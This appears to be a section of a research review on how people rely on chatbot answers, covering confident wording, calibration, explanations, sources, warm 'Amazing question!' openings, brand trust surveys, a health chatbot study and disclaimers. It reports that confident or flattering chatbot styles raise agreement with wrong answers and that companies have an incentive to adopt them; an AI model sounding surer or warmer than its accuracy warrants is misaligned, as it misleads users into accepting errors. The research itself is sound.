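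The agents used the same kinds of opening in every subject, but players relied on the agents more for mathematics. When an answer opened with moderate confidence, such as "I believe it's...", players relied on the agent 59% of the time in college mathematics and 60% in abstract algebra, compared with 50% to 53% in law, religion and philosophy. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people still think of AI as a machine for calculating. The pattern was less clear for very confident openings, with players relying on the agent more often in philosophy (89%) than in abstract algebra (87%).

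### Confident wording

Zhou and colleagues used the same game to study tone. Another 50 people answered 30 geography questions with each of two agents, one usually confident and the other usually unsure. Players relied on expressions of certainty 95% of the time, on moderately confident ones about half the time, and on doubtful ones such as "It could be..." 10% of the time. The game probably exaggerates the effect of tone, because players had no other clue, whereas a chatbot user can also see the answer and judge whether it makes sense.

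A confident style also improved the agent's reputation. Players rated the confident agent's competence at 3.35 out of 5, compared with 2.45 for the unsure agent, and 74% were willing to work with the confident agent again, compared with 40% for the unsure one. A company that wants people to return to its chatbot therefore has a reason to make it sound confident.

Players judged each phrase against how confident the agent usually sounded. They relied on moderately confident phrases about five percentage points more when they came from the agent that usually sounded unsure. For example, "I'm pretty sure" sounds more confident from an agent that is normally in doubt than from one that is normally certain.

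Zhou and colleagues left out plain statements such as "The answer is..." because they had found in earlier research that people rarely override them. A chatbot can therefore be persuasive just by expressing no doubt, even if it doesn't claim to be certain.

### What models know and what readers think they know

Confident wording would do less harm if chatbots used it only when they were likely to be right. An LLM assigns probabilities to possible words, and these probabilities contain some information about whether its answer is right. Researchers can use them to calculate the probability the model assigns to its answer being correct, but users normally see only the text.

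*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. Each of 301 US participants saw 40 questions with an AI's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all since overtaken by newer models. Steyvers told UC Irvine (2025) that there is "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know", which the study measured in two ways.

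The calibration gap concerns whether confidence matches accuracy. To measure it, the researchers sorted answers into groups by confidence and calculated:

calibration error = the sum, over all groups, of (share of answers in the group × difference between average confidence and share correct)

Suppose a reader is 90% confident about 60 answers, of which 60% are right, and 50% confident about another 40, of which 45% are right. The reader's calibration error is the weighted average gap between confidence and accuracy, 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20, where zero is perfect calibration. Readers who saw the AI's ordinary explanations had a much larger calibration error than the models did, and on multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they were overconfident.

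The discrimination gap is the difference between how well models' internal confidence and readers' confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. The measure is how often a randomly chosen right answer receives more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% of the time by guessing. For the models' internal confidence, the rate was 75% for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 78% for GPT-4o. For readers, it was 59% or 60%. The models' explanations left out most of the information in their internal confidence about which answers were wrong.

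Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which model confidence was low, so the set was unusually hard for the models, which answered only 50% to 63% correctly. Readers who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would therefore have looked overconfident. The difficulty of the questions does not explain the discrimination gap, however, because that gap depends only on whether readers were more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

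Most participants also knew too little to correct the AI. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions.

### Length

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations for 179 of the participants. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had a median of 24 to 34. A third version had no explanation, just a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The researchers also varied how sure the AI sounded, which strongly affected readers' confidence at every length.

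Readers were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long explanations. But the explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a pair of one right and one wrong answer, readers were more confident in the right one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with no explanation, a difference small enough to be chance.

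### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether links to sources help more than explanations. They asked 308 US adults eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from "Theta", a fictional AI, and were not told that it was right exactly half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The table's last column averages participants' accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers.

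| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

In a study by Kim and colleagues, when an AI's answers came with no explanation or sources, people agreed with the wrong ones more often than the right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers sounded plausible.

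Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. An explanation raised participants' average rating of how well Theta justified its answer from 2.58 to 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right, and from 2.81 to 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer from 65% to 28%. Kim and colleagues think that people without the time or knowledge to assess an explanation rely on superficial cues, such as how fluent it is.

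Sources worked better. On their own, they raised agreement with right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. The links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and the researchers found them all real and relevant, and generally accurate.

189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Some of this difference may arise because careful people click more.

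Several participants also wrote that an answer seemed more credible just because it had sources. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised participants' average confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, even though fewer of them agreed with Theta. Irrelevant or false links might also have made the answer seem more credible, even though readers couldn't have used them to check it.

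### Contradictions

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction that revealed the error. For example, Theta's answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half.

In a study by Kim and colleagues, participants agreed with 70% of the AI's wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally in the AI's text and were not planted. There were only three examples, so something else about those questions could account for the difference. Even so, the 70% is striking, because the explanations were under 180 words and needed no special knowledge to follow.

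### Warmth

Many chatbots greet their users and praise their questions. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues had 50 people play the trivia game with two agents that differed only in that one began half its replies with a polite phrase such as "I'm happy to help!". These greetings raised ratings of the agent's warmth by 33% and its competence by 8%, but raised reliance by only 1.7%.

The published version of this research gives a much larger figure. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2025), drawing on nine studies with 450 participants, write that polite openings lead people to see a model as more competent and to rely on it 30% more. In the 2024 version, 30% was the difference in reliance between users who thought the polite agent more competent and users who thought it less competent. That difference does not show that greetings caused the extra reliance, since people who already liked the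 agent may have both rated it as more competent and relied on it more. The 1.7% figure is the better estimate of a greeting's effect in that experiment.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested a stronger form of warmth in a more realistic setting. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot whose first answer was wrong half the time. The neutral version just answered, while the warm version opened with "Amazing question!" and gave the same answer with emojis and emotional language. Participants could search the web or use other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

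The warm style roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer, which would raise an even chance of agreeing to about two in three. This result only just reached statistical significance, so the evidence is weaker than the size of the effect suggests. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large and only just missed significance, so warmth may make people more likely to agree whether the answer is right or wrong. Users of the warm chatbot also did not give significantly fewer correct answers when it was wrong.

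Warmth did not detectably change how often people checked. That depended mostly on the person. Of the participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 never opened one. People who said they trusted chatbots checked less, but Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, so the task may have influenced some of those answers. Pyae's survey had found almost no link between trust and checking, but it relied on people's accounts of their own habits, while Yazan and colleagues recorded the pages participants opened.

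Consulting other AI tools made people more accurate, but opening more web pages did not. The researchers had chosen questions for which a web search turns up tempting wrong answers. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The answer is a tigress from Champawat, but a hasty reader could settle on the malaria mosquito, which was the chatbot's wrong answer. Participants in Kim's study did better when they opened a source, but their links tended to contain the right information.

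### Position on the page

Yazan and colleagues note that most search engines now show AI-generated summaries above the ordinary results. A summary placed there could gain authority because people read it first, or because they assume that a search engine puts its best answer at the top. Yazan and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people can become anchored to the first source they see.

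The experiment does not show how much an answer's position matters, because every participant saw the chatbot's answer before searching. The search button also led to a version of Google's results without an AI summary. To isolate the effect of position, researchers would have to show the same summary above the results to some people and below them to others.

Placing source links above an answer's explanation might also encourage people to check them. Kim and colleagues suggest this so that readers see the evidence before the persuasive text, but they did not test it. In their experiment, people clicked on sources slightly less often when there was an explanation to read (25% of the time compared with 28%, when the answer was right), though the difference could be due to chance.

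## Does the name on the product change how far its answers are trusted?

Far more people say they trust ChatGPT than any other chatbot, but much of its lead is due to more people having heard of it. Among people with an opinion about each product, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot are trusted at least as widely. These figures come from surveys of attitudes to brands, so they can't show whether someone would believe an answer more if it appeared under a different name.

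### Trust and awareness

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) describes a survey of about 2,000 people in each of six countries: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. The Institute, which studies journalism at the University of Oxford, found that 29% of people trusted ChatGPT, 18% Gemini, and 12% each Copilot and Meta AI. But nobody can trust a product they have never heard of, so each of these figures depends on two others:

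share who trust a product = share who have heard of it × share of those people who trust it

PPC Land's *Public trust in AI generated news remains low despite rising usage* gives awareness figures from the same survey, which let us separate the two. The table's distrust figures are calculated from the Institute's published net trust scores, the share who trust a product minus the share who distrust it.

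| Product | Had heard of it | Trusted it | Distrusted it | Trust among those who had heard of it | Trust among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 73% | 29% | 17% | 40% | 63% |
| Gemini | 50% | 18% | 11% | 36% | 62% |
| Copilot | – | 12% | 7% | – | 63% |
| Meta AI | 46% | 12% | 16% | 26% | 43% |

If Gemini had been as well known as ChatGPT, and the same share of those who had heard of it had still trusted it, 26% of the public would have trusted it instead of 18%, and ChatGPT's lead would have been 3 points rather than 11. The 26% estimate may be slightly too high, because people who had not heard of Gemini may be less interested in AI and slower to trust it.

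The last column leaves out everyone who neither trusted nor distrusted a product. On that measure ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot are level, and only Meta AI scores lower. Nearly as many people knew Meta AI as knew Gemini, so obscurity doesn't explain its low score.

Awareness also complicates comparisons between chatbots and the AI-written answers that search engines put above their results. Nielsen (2025), in *3 key findings from new report on generative AI use*, reports that the search answers had higher net trust than any standalone tool. But the search answers were trusted by 50% of the people who had seen them, while the chatbot scores include people who had never heard of the chatbot. Comparing that 50% with the 40% of people aware of ChatGPT who trusted it would be fairer. Even that comparison favours the search answers, because seeing an answer takes more contact with a product than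 hearing its name.

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers nine countries. Its lead author, Simon (2026), reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 75% of people who had asked an AI factual questions trusted its answers, as did 76% of those who had asked it for advice. Differences in awareness can't distort these figures, since everyone counted had used an AI. However, people who distrust chatbots are less likely to use one, so users probably trust them more than the public as a whole would. Convenience was a reason for using AI for 64%, but only 21% said they used it because it gave them more reliable information than other sources.

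### Company names

The polling firm Morning Consult asks Americans every day whether they trust particular brands "to do the right thing". The results for March and April 2026, from Laughlin (2026), in *The AI Trust Report*, include the share of people with no opinion, so they allow the same correction:

| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Trust among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
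| Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 47% | 70% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | 65% |
| Perplexity | 20% | 12% | 68% | 63% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 16% | 16% | 68% | 50% |

Equal shares of adults trust Gemini and Meta AI, but twice as many distrust Meta AI as distrust Gemini. Fewer than half as many adults trust Anthropic, which makes Claude, as trust Meta AI, but Anthropic's ratio of trust to distrust is better. Only about a quarter of Americans have any opinion of Anthropic, and they probably follow AI closely. If the company became as well known as Meta, its ratio could change a good deal.

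Many of these opinions can't come from experience with the product. Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that 24% of US adults had ever used Gemini, 17% Copilot and 14% Meta AI, while 37% or 38% trusted each of them in Morning Consult's polls. Some people may use Gemini or Copilot inside another product without noticing, but the gap is probably too wide for that to explain all of it. Familiarity with the parent company is a plausible explanation. Meta AI is the only brand in the table that most people who don't use AI have an opinion about, which Laughlin attributes to the prominence of Facebook and Meta. He also thinks Google's reputation has helped Gemini in Japan, where Google Search is the most trusted brand of any kind.

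In the US, ChatGPT's net trust was +18 and OpenAI's was about +9, which gives a rough comparison between a product's name and its company's. Some of that difference could again be due to awareness, because a better-known brand can have a larger net score even if opinion among people who know it is split the same way.

Trust in individual brands has also changed in different directions, so people evidently don't judge AI companies only as a group. In the year to April 2026, net trust in the US rose by 6 points for Gemini and 1.4 for Anthropic, but fell by 2.2 for OpenAI, 5 for Meta AI and 5.5 for xAI, which makes Grok.

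Trusting a company to do the right thing is different from believing its chatbot's answers. A person could think OpenAI is careless with personal data and still believe what ChatGPT says about the boiling point of ethanol. Accuracy ratings are therefore a closer measure of perceived authority than ratings of trust in the company. According to EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead*, consumers consider ChatGPT and Gemini the two most accurate AI platforms, followed by Claude. That is close to how they would rank by fame, so such a ranking may have the same weakness as the raw trust figures.

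### The same name in different countries

Morning Consult tracks trust in ChatGPT in 28 countries, and net trust ranges from +80 in Nigeria and +73 in India to +11 in the UK and +3 in Canada. The ChatGPT name therefore can't have one fixed effect on how people receive an answer. If it makes people trust answers more, the effect is probably much larger in Nigeria than in Canada.

Measured levels of trust also depend on the pollster. In the summer of 2025, the Reuters Institute found that more people in the UK distrusted ChatGPT than trusted it. Morning Consult's UK score was +11 in April 2026, up 4.6 points over the year, which implies a score of about +7 in April 2025. The two surveys disagreed about whether trust or distrust was more common at nearly the same time. They used different questions and samples, so comparing brands within one survey is safer than comparing results from different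 surveys.

A product's country of origin might also affect trust. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model drew wide news coverage in January 2025, had net trust of −4 across the six countries the Reuters Institute surveyed, though it was +3 in Argentina. This is weak evidence about the effect of a Chinese name, because DeepSeek also differs from ChatGPT in age, fame and press coverage, and only about 20% of people had heard of it. Meta AI, from an American company, had the same net score.

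### Testing a brand name

To find out whether a name changes belief, researchers would need to put different names on the same answer. Beckmann and colleagues and Landrum and colleagues both attributed health advice to ChatGPT, but they compared it with advice from human experts, a generic "AI nurse" or an unnamed source, not a rival product. Researchers could test brands by showing people one answer under the names ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and DeepSeek, under an invented name, and under no name. Comparing the real names with the last two conditions would show whether a famous name increases trust or a distrusted one reduces it, which Hovland and Weiss had to leave open.

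Some of the answers would have to be wrong, because a name that makes people more likely to accept right and wrong answers alike does not make their judgments more accurate. Participants would also need to make their own estimate or choice, since their behaviour may differ from their ratings. Afterwards, the researchers could ask them which products they had heard of and which they had used. To test nationality separately, the researchers could tell some participants that an invented chatbot came from a French company and tell others that the same chatbot came from a Chinese or American one.

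With seven names and one answer per person, the experiment would need about 2,700 people, or 390 per name, to have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference (*d* = 0.2) between a given pair. Any difference is likely to be small. Hovland and Weiss compared names that nearly all their students trusted with names that hardly any did, whereas among Americans with an opinion, trust in Gemini and trust in DeepSeek are only 22 points apart.

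### A health department's chatbot

One experiment on identity varied who a chatbot appeared to speak for. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, worked with 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. All were women, with an average of 15 years in the job, and none had used an LLM chatbot before. They saw pictures of WhatsApp conversations with four chatbots that gave the same advice in different guises:

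- *Info-Bot* had a picture of a robot and simply stated the advice.
- *ASHA-Bot*, named after the workers' official title, Accredited Social Health Activist, said what most of their colleagues did, as in "84% ASHAs in your block".
- *ASHA-Friend-Bot* told a story about one colleague, such as "Radhika, an ASHA in your area".
- *Health-Dept-Bot* carried the health department's emblem and opened with phrases like "As per Health Department guidelines".

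Each worker first compared the chatbots in pairs and picked the ones she preferred. She then read four answers and said whether she would follow the advice in each. Two were to routine questions, such as when to give the tuberculosis vaccine, and two were to questions where official guidance is hard to carry out, such as what to do when a family opposes a hospital birth. About half of the answers were wrong.

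| Chatbot | Preferred in its pair | Right answers followed, routine | Wrong answers followed, routine | Right answers followed, difficult | Wrong answers followed, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Info-Bot* | 36% | 81.8% | 55.6% | 85.7% | 53.3% |
| *ASHA-Bot* | 59% | 86.7% | 57.1% | 71.4% | 80.0% |
| *ASHA-Friend-Bot* | 87% | 75.0% | 90.0% | 93.8% | 100% |
| *Health-Dept-Bot* | 18% | 90.5% | 9.1% | 88.9% | 7.1% |

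On routine questions, workers followed 19 of the health department chatbot's 21 right answers (90.5%) and 1 of its 11 wrong ones (9.1%). Across routine and difficult questions combined, they followed 2 of its 25 wrong answers, compared with 18 of 33 from *Info-Bot* and 34 of 36 from *ASHA-Friend-Bot*. With only 25 cases, the true rate for the health department's chatbot could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 26%, which is still well below the rates observed for the other two.

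In the interviews, workers said that the officially named chatbot's stiff, bureaucratic style interrupted their routine and reminded them of their training, although an official name might be expected to make people defer. One worker who already knew the right answer said she "slowed down and compared", and so noticed the mistake. The friendly chatbot had the opposite effect. Workers who were unsure took a colleague's example as evidence, and one accepted false advice about a measles vaccine because she thought it might be an update she had missed.

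Another possible explanation is the wording of the wrong answers. When a family opposed a hospital birth, *Health-Dept-Bot* wrongly said that, under department guidelines, workers should not insist. These workers were unusually well placed to check that claim, since anyone who had learned the guidelines could recognise it as false. *ASHA-Friend-Bot* gave the same bad advice by saying that a colleague had stopped counselling such a family, which could easily be true. A patient who had never seen the guidelines could not spot the official bot's error this way, and might well defer to the emblem.

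The study also can't show how much the name alone contributed, because the picture and the wording changed with it. The questions were not spread perfectly evenly across the chatbots, so some chatbots may have been given wrong answers that were easier to spot. Participants saw still images rather than holding a conversation. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that with regular use the official style could become routine and stop prompting people to reflect.

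The results are awkward for a developer who goes by user preference. Workers picked *ASHA-Friend-Bot* in 53 of 61 comparisons and *Health-Dept-Bot* in 11, and one complained that the official chatbot seemed to be "checking me instead of helping me". Wadhwa and colleagues propose combining the two approaches by telling a colleague's story and then citing the guideline, but did not test this.

### Government names

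Outside a health service, a government's name could lower trust in an AI product. In Morning Consult's survey of 1,048 US adults in May 2026, people who thought the federal government could not be trusted to use AI responsibly outnumbered those who thought it could by 28 percentage points. The gap was 22 points for state and local government, 14 for AI companies and 1 for healthcare providers and hospitals. Americans might therefore trust a hospital's chatbot more than a federal agency's, even if both ran on the same LLM.

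The Reuters Institute found a similar reluctance in its 2025 survey, where government was one of only three sectors in which more people expected AI to make their dealings worse than better. *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Giglietto, 2026), which summarizes the following year's survey, links continued pessimism about governments to a perception that they are dishonest. A person who suspects a chatbot's operator of dishonesty has reason to doubt even the answers that the chatbot is capable of getting right.

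Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 9 Public Opinion* (2026) reports that 31% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 81% of Singaporeans and a global average of 54%. A government logo might therefore make people trust an answer more in Singapore and less in the US. But trusting a government to regulate AI is different from trusting it to use AI responsibly or to give correct answers, and someone with a low opinion of the government may still believe its chatbot about how to renew a passport.

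### Job titles

A name such as "AI doctor" or "AI nurse" uses a title that normally indicates training and a licence. In the experiment by Landrum and colleagues, the title seemed to have little effect, since the "AI nurse" got about the same ratings as ChatGPT. Most people know that a chatbot has no nursing training, so they may discount the title. Alternatively, the title and ChatGPT's fame may have raised ratings by about the same amount. This can't be ruled out because the experiment had no AI adviser without either.

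What people learn about a system may affect their trust more than its title does. Wadhwa and colleagues cite an experiment by Kollerup and colleagues in which descriptions of an "AI dermatologist's" ability and integrity changed how far people said they trusted it, although the medical information stayed the same. To isolate the effect of the title, researchers could call one unfamiliar chatbot a "health assistant" for some people and an "AI doctor" for others, with the same description and the same mix of right and wrong answers. The main comparison would be how far each group trusts the wrong answers, because "assistant" suggests a helper whose work somebody else will check, while "doctor" suggests that the checking is done.

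## Do disclaimers and statements of uncertainty make people more careful?

Many chatbots show a disclaimer, a general warning that they can make mistakes, which applies equally to every answer. A chatbot can also attach an uncertainty statement to a single answer, such as "I'm not sure, but...", or highlight the least certain words. In several experiments, such warnings led people to accept fewer wrong answers. They have less often made people's final answers more accurate, and some may also make people less likely to accept right answers.

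A warning helps only if users notice it, understand that it applies to the answer on the screen, and change their behaviour more for wrong answers than for right ones. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) describes a research review that divides this last step further, because a user may doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and miss the mistake. The review covered chatbots that represent organisations such as hospitals and banks. It found that warnings had weak and mixed effects, and that most studies had measured reliance rather than doubt or checking.

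### The cost of a general warning

The user in the earlier example received 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and accepted 76 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones. Suppose a disclaimer makes this user ten percentage points less likely to accept any answer. The user now accepts 68 right answers and 12 wrong ones, which is eight fewer right answers and two fewer wrong ones. The disclaimer therefore helps only if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which is probably the case for drug doses but probably not for film recommendations.

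When a warning lowers acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same number of points, the break-even point depends only on the AI's accuracy:

break-even cost ratio = right answers given ÷ wrong answers given

An AI that is right 80% of the time gives 4 right answers for every wrong one, and an AI that is right 95% of the time gives 19. Researchers often use an AI that is wrong about half the time, so that they can see how people respond to both right and wrong answers. Such an AI gives only about one right answer for every wrong one, so general suspicion does little harm in the experiment, and a warning can look more useful than it would be with an accurate chatbot.

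The calculation assumes that a user who rejects a right answer goes without it. A user who instead looks the question up and finds the same answer loses only a few minutes, so a warning does less harm if it leads people to check the answer than if it leads them to reject it.

### A disclaimer, highlighted words and a missing answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three kinds of warning in an experiment with 400 US adults. Each participant answered two logic questions from the LSAT, an entrance test for law schools, and estimated from photographs how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. After giving a first answer, participants read advice generated by GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw the plain advice, and each of the others saw it with one change:

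- *Disclaimer:* the advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".
- *Highlighting:* red or pink shading marked words to which the model had assigned a low probability.
- *Implicit answer:* the advice argued for an answer without stating it, or left out the last step of the calculation.

The LSAT advice was right about half the time. The table covers cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice. The last column is the first rate divided by the second, so a value of 1 would mean people followed right and wrong advice equally often.

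| LSAT advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| With implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

The disclaimer significantly improved the ratio (p = 0.04), but this is weak evidence because it was the only significant result among the 12 such comparisons Bo and colleagues made across the two tasks. The groups did not differ significantly in final accuracy.

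Highlighting and the implicit answer significantly reduced overreliance, by 18 and 19 percentage points. People who saw them also followed correct advice less often, by 14 and 8 points, although these decreases could be due to chance. If the estimates for highlighting are correct, its value depends heavily on the AI's accuracy. In 100 disagreements with an AI that was right half the time, highlighting would prevent nine errors and lose seven right answers. If the AI were right in 80, highlighting would prevent about four errors and lose 11 right answers.

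None of the changes significantly improved the ratio for the jars. The implicit answer discouraged people most from following the advice. The share who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved at all towards unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%. Participants had to finish the calculation themselves to learn what the AI recommended, and some may have decided it wasn't worth the effort.

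Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had used the advice well. On the LSAT questions, confidence rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the advice than after right ones. Confidence was a somewhat better guide in the disclaimer group, where it rose less after participants followed wrong advice than after they followed right advice.

Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult outside sources, so the reminder to verify could only make them think again. Participants in every group also had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. This probably made them more careful, because they had an answer of their own to defend, unlike someone who asks a chatbot first.

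### Warnings when the AI is often wrong

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) found a more selective effect. They showed 419 US adults 18 questions with answers written by GPT-3.5. Six answers were true, six contained subtle inventions and six blatant ones, such as a claim that something white was neon green. For about half the participants, every answer came with a warning, modelled on ChatGPT's own, that it might contain inaccurate information.

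| Type of answer | Rated accuracy without warning (1 to 5) | Rated accuracy with warning |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Blatantly false | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered ratings of false answers without lowering ratings of true ones. A warning that did this in everyday use would prevent errors with almost no downside. But the effect was modest. Participants called subtly false answers inaccurate 32% of the time with the warning and 25% without it, so even with the warning they missed about two thirds of them. The warning also did not significantly reduce how often people liked or shared false answers.

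The study may also overstate how selective a warning is in practice. The researchers deliberately made two thirds of the answers false, and many of the inventions were absurd enough to spot once a reader was looking for them. A chatbot's ordinary mistakes are probably closer to the subtle inventions. Participants only rated the answers, so the study doesn't show whether the warning would have changed a decision.

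In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested a disclaimer on 199 students in a database course at a Canadian university. The students completed an assignment with access to a tutor built on GPT-4, and their decisions counted towards their course grade. For some students, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to check the information. The first question turned out to be hard for the tutor, and students who revised their answers after getting its advice lost an average of 0.10 of a mark out of 1, while their confidence rose by almost a point out of 7.

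Students who saw the disclaimer lost 0.05 of a mark, compared with 0.14 for the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Their messages to the tutor were also longer, averaging 26 words instead of 22, perhaps because they explained their questions more fully. The result suggests that a disclaimer can protect people from bad advice. But the students would have done better on this question by ignoring the tutor, so the result doesn't show how much a disclaimer would hurt their marks when the advice is good.

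No student mentioned the disclaimer directly in their comments. Several asked for citations or links to course material, and one wanted a guarantee that "any mistakes are on [LLM Tutor] and not on me", whereas a disclaimer makes the student responsible for checking.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

Unlike a disclaimer, a statement of uncertainty can give people a clue about which answers are wrong. In an early test, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024, *I'm Not Sure, But*) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For one group, half of the answers opened with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...", and for another, half opened with an impersonal phrase such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems...".

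The first-person phrases made participants less confident in the AI and less likely to agree with it, and made their own answers more accurate. The questions were yes-or-no and the AI was right half the time, so accuracy would not have changed if agreement with right and wrong answers had fallen equally. Agreement with wrong answers must therefore have fallen more, as an exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues also suggests. The researchers had spread the phrases evenly over right and wrong answers, so the phrases gave no clue to which were wrong. Participants could use other sources, and the expressions of doubt may have prompted them to check.

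The impersonal phrases had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This does not establish that "I'm not sure" works better than "there is uncertainty", because the difference between the two effects may not itself be significant.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, adapted this design and obtained less encouraging results. They gave 192 US graduates eight difficult medical questions, again with an AI that was right half the time. The AI's answers came with uncertainty estimates for the whole answer, each step of the argument or each word, instead of doubtful phrases.

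| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each step | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Marking uncertain words increased people's agreement with the AI by about six points, for both right and wrong answers. Readers may have taken the unmarked words as confirmed, or may have been impressed that the system could mark its uncertainty in such detail. In the LSAT experiment, by contrast, highlighting made people follow the AI less. The two studies used different tasks and displays, and neither found that highlighting improved accuracy.

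Participants checked answers less often when they saw an uncertainty estimate for each step. They clicked on a source link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no estimates, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display was clear enough for people to judge the answer from it instead of consulting outside sources. Relying on the display would be sensible if the estimates were accurate, but LLMs are often overconfident when they are wrong, and the researchers did not select answers with accurate estimates. Seeing the estimates made participants less sure of themselves but did not make them more accurate.

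Villavicencio and colleagues' study shows that displaying more information about uncertainty can make people check less. It doesn't overturn the earlier study's finding about "I'm not sure", because it tested numbers and diagrams rather than phrases expressing doubt, and had only 48 people in each group.

### A warning on the doubtful answers only

An uncertainty statement could work much better than a disclaimer if the AI used it mainly when it was wrong. Steyvers and colleagues found that GPT-4o's internal confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 78% of the time. An uncertainty statement that distinguished right from wrong answers about this well could appear on 12 of the 20 wrong answers in the running example and 16 of the 80 right ones. If it made the user 50 percentage points less likely to accept those answers, the user would accept six fewer wrong answers and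 eight fewer right ones.

| Warning | Errors prevented | Right answers lost | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer, acceptance down 10 points | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Flag on doubtful answers, acceptance of those down 50 points | 6 | 8 | 1.3 |

The disclaimer and the flag lead people to reject the same number of right answers, but the flag prevents three times as many errors. The flag is worth using if accepting an error is at least a third worse than rejecting a right answer. Its advantage depends on how well it separates wrong answers from right ones, and the experiments with medical questions did not test a good flag. One expressed doubt equally often in right and wrong answers, and the other used whatever estimates the model produced. A better test would use an AI with a known accuracy of 80% or 90% and compare a flag based on its measured confidence with a disclaimer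 and with no warning.

### Do people stop noticing?

People who see the same warning every day may stop reading it. Engineers call the same problem with alarms "alarm fatigue". Putting a disclaimer on every answer makes this more likely, because if an AI is right 95% of the time, 95 of every 100 warnings appear on correct answers. Bo, Wan and Anderson therefore expect disclaimers to work best for new or occasional users. They suggest varying the wording or showing the warning only where errors are common.

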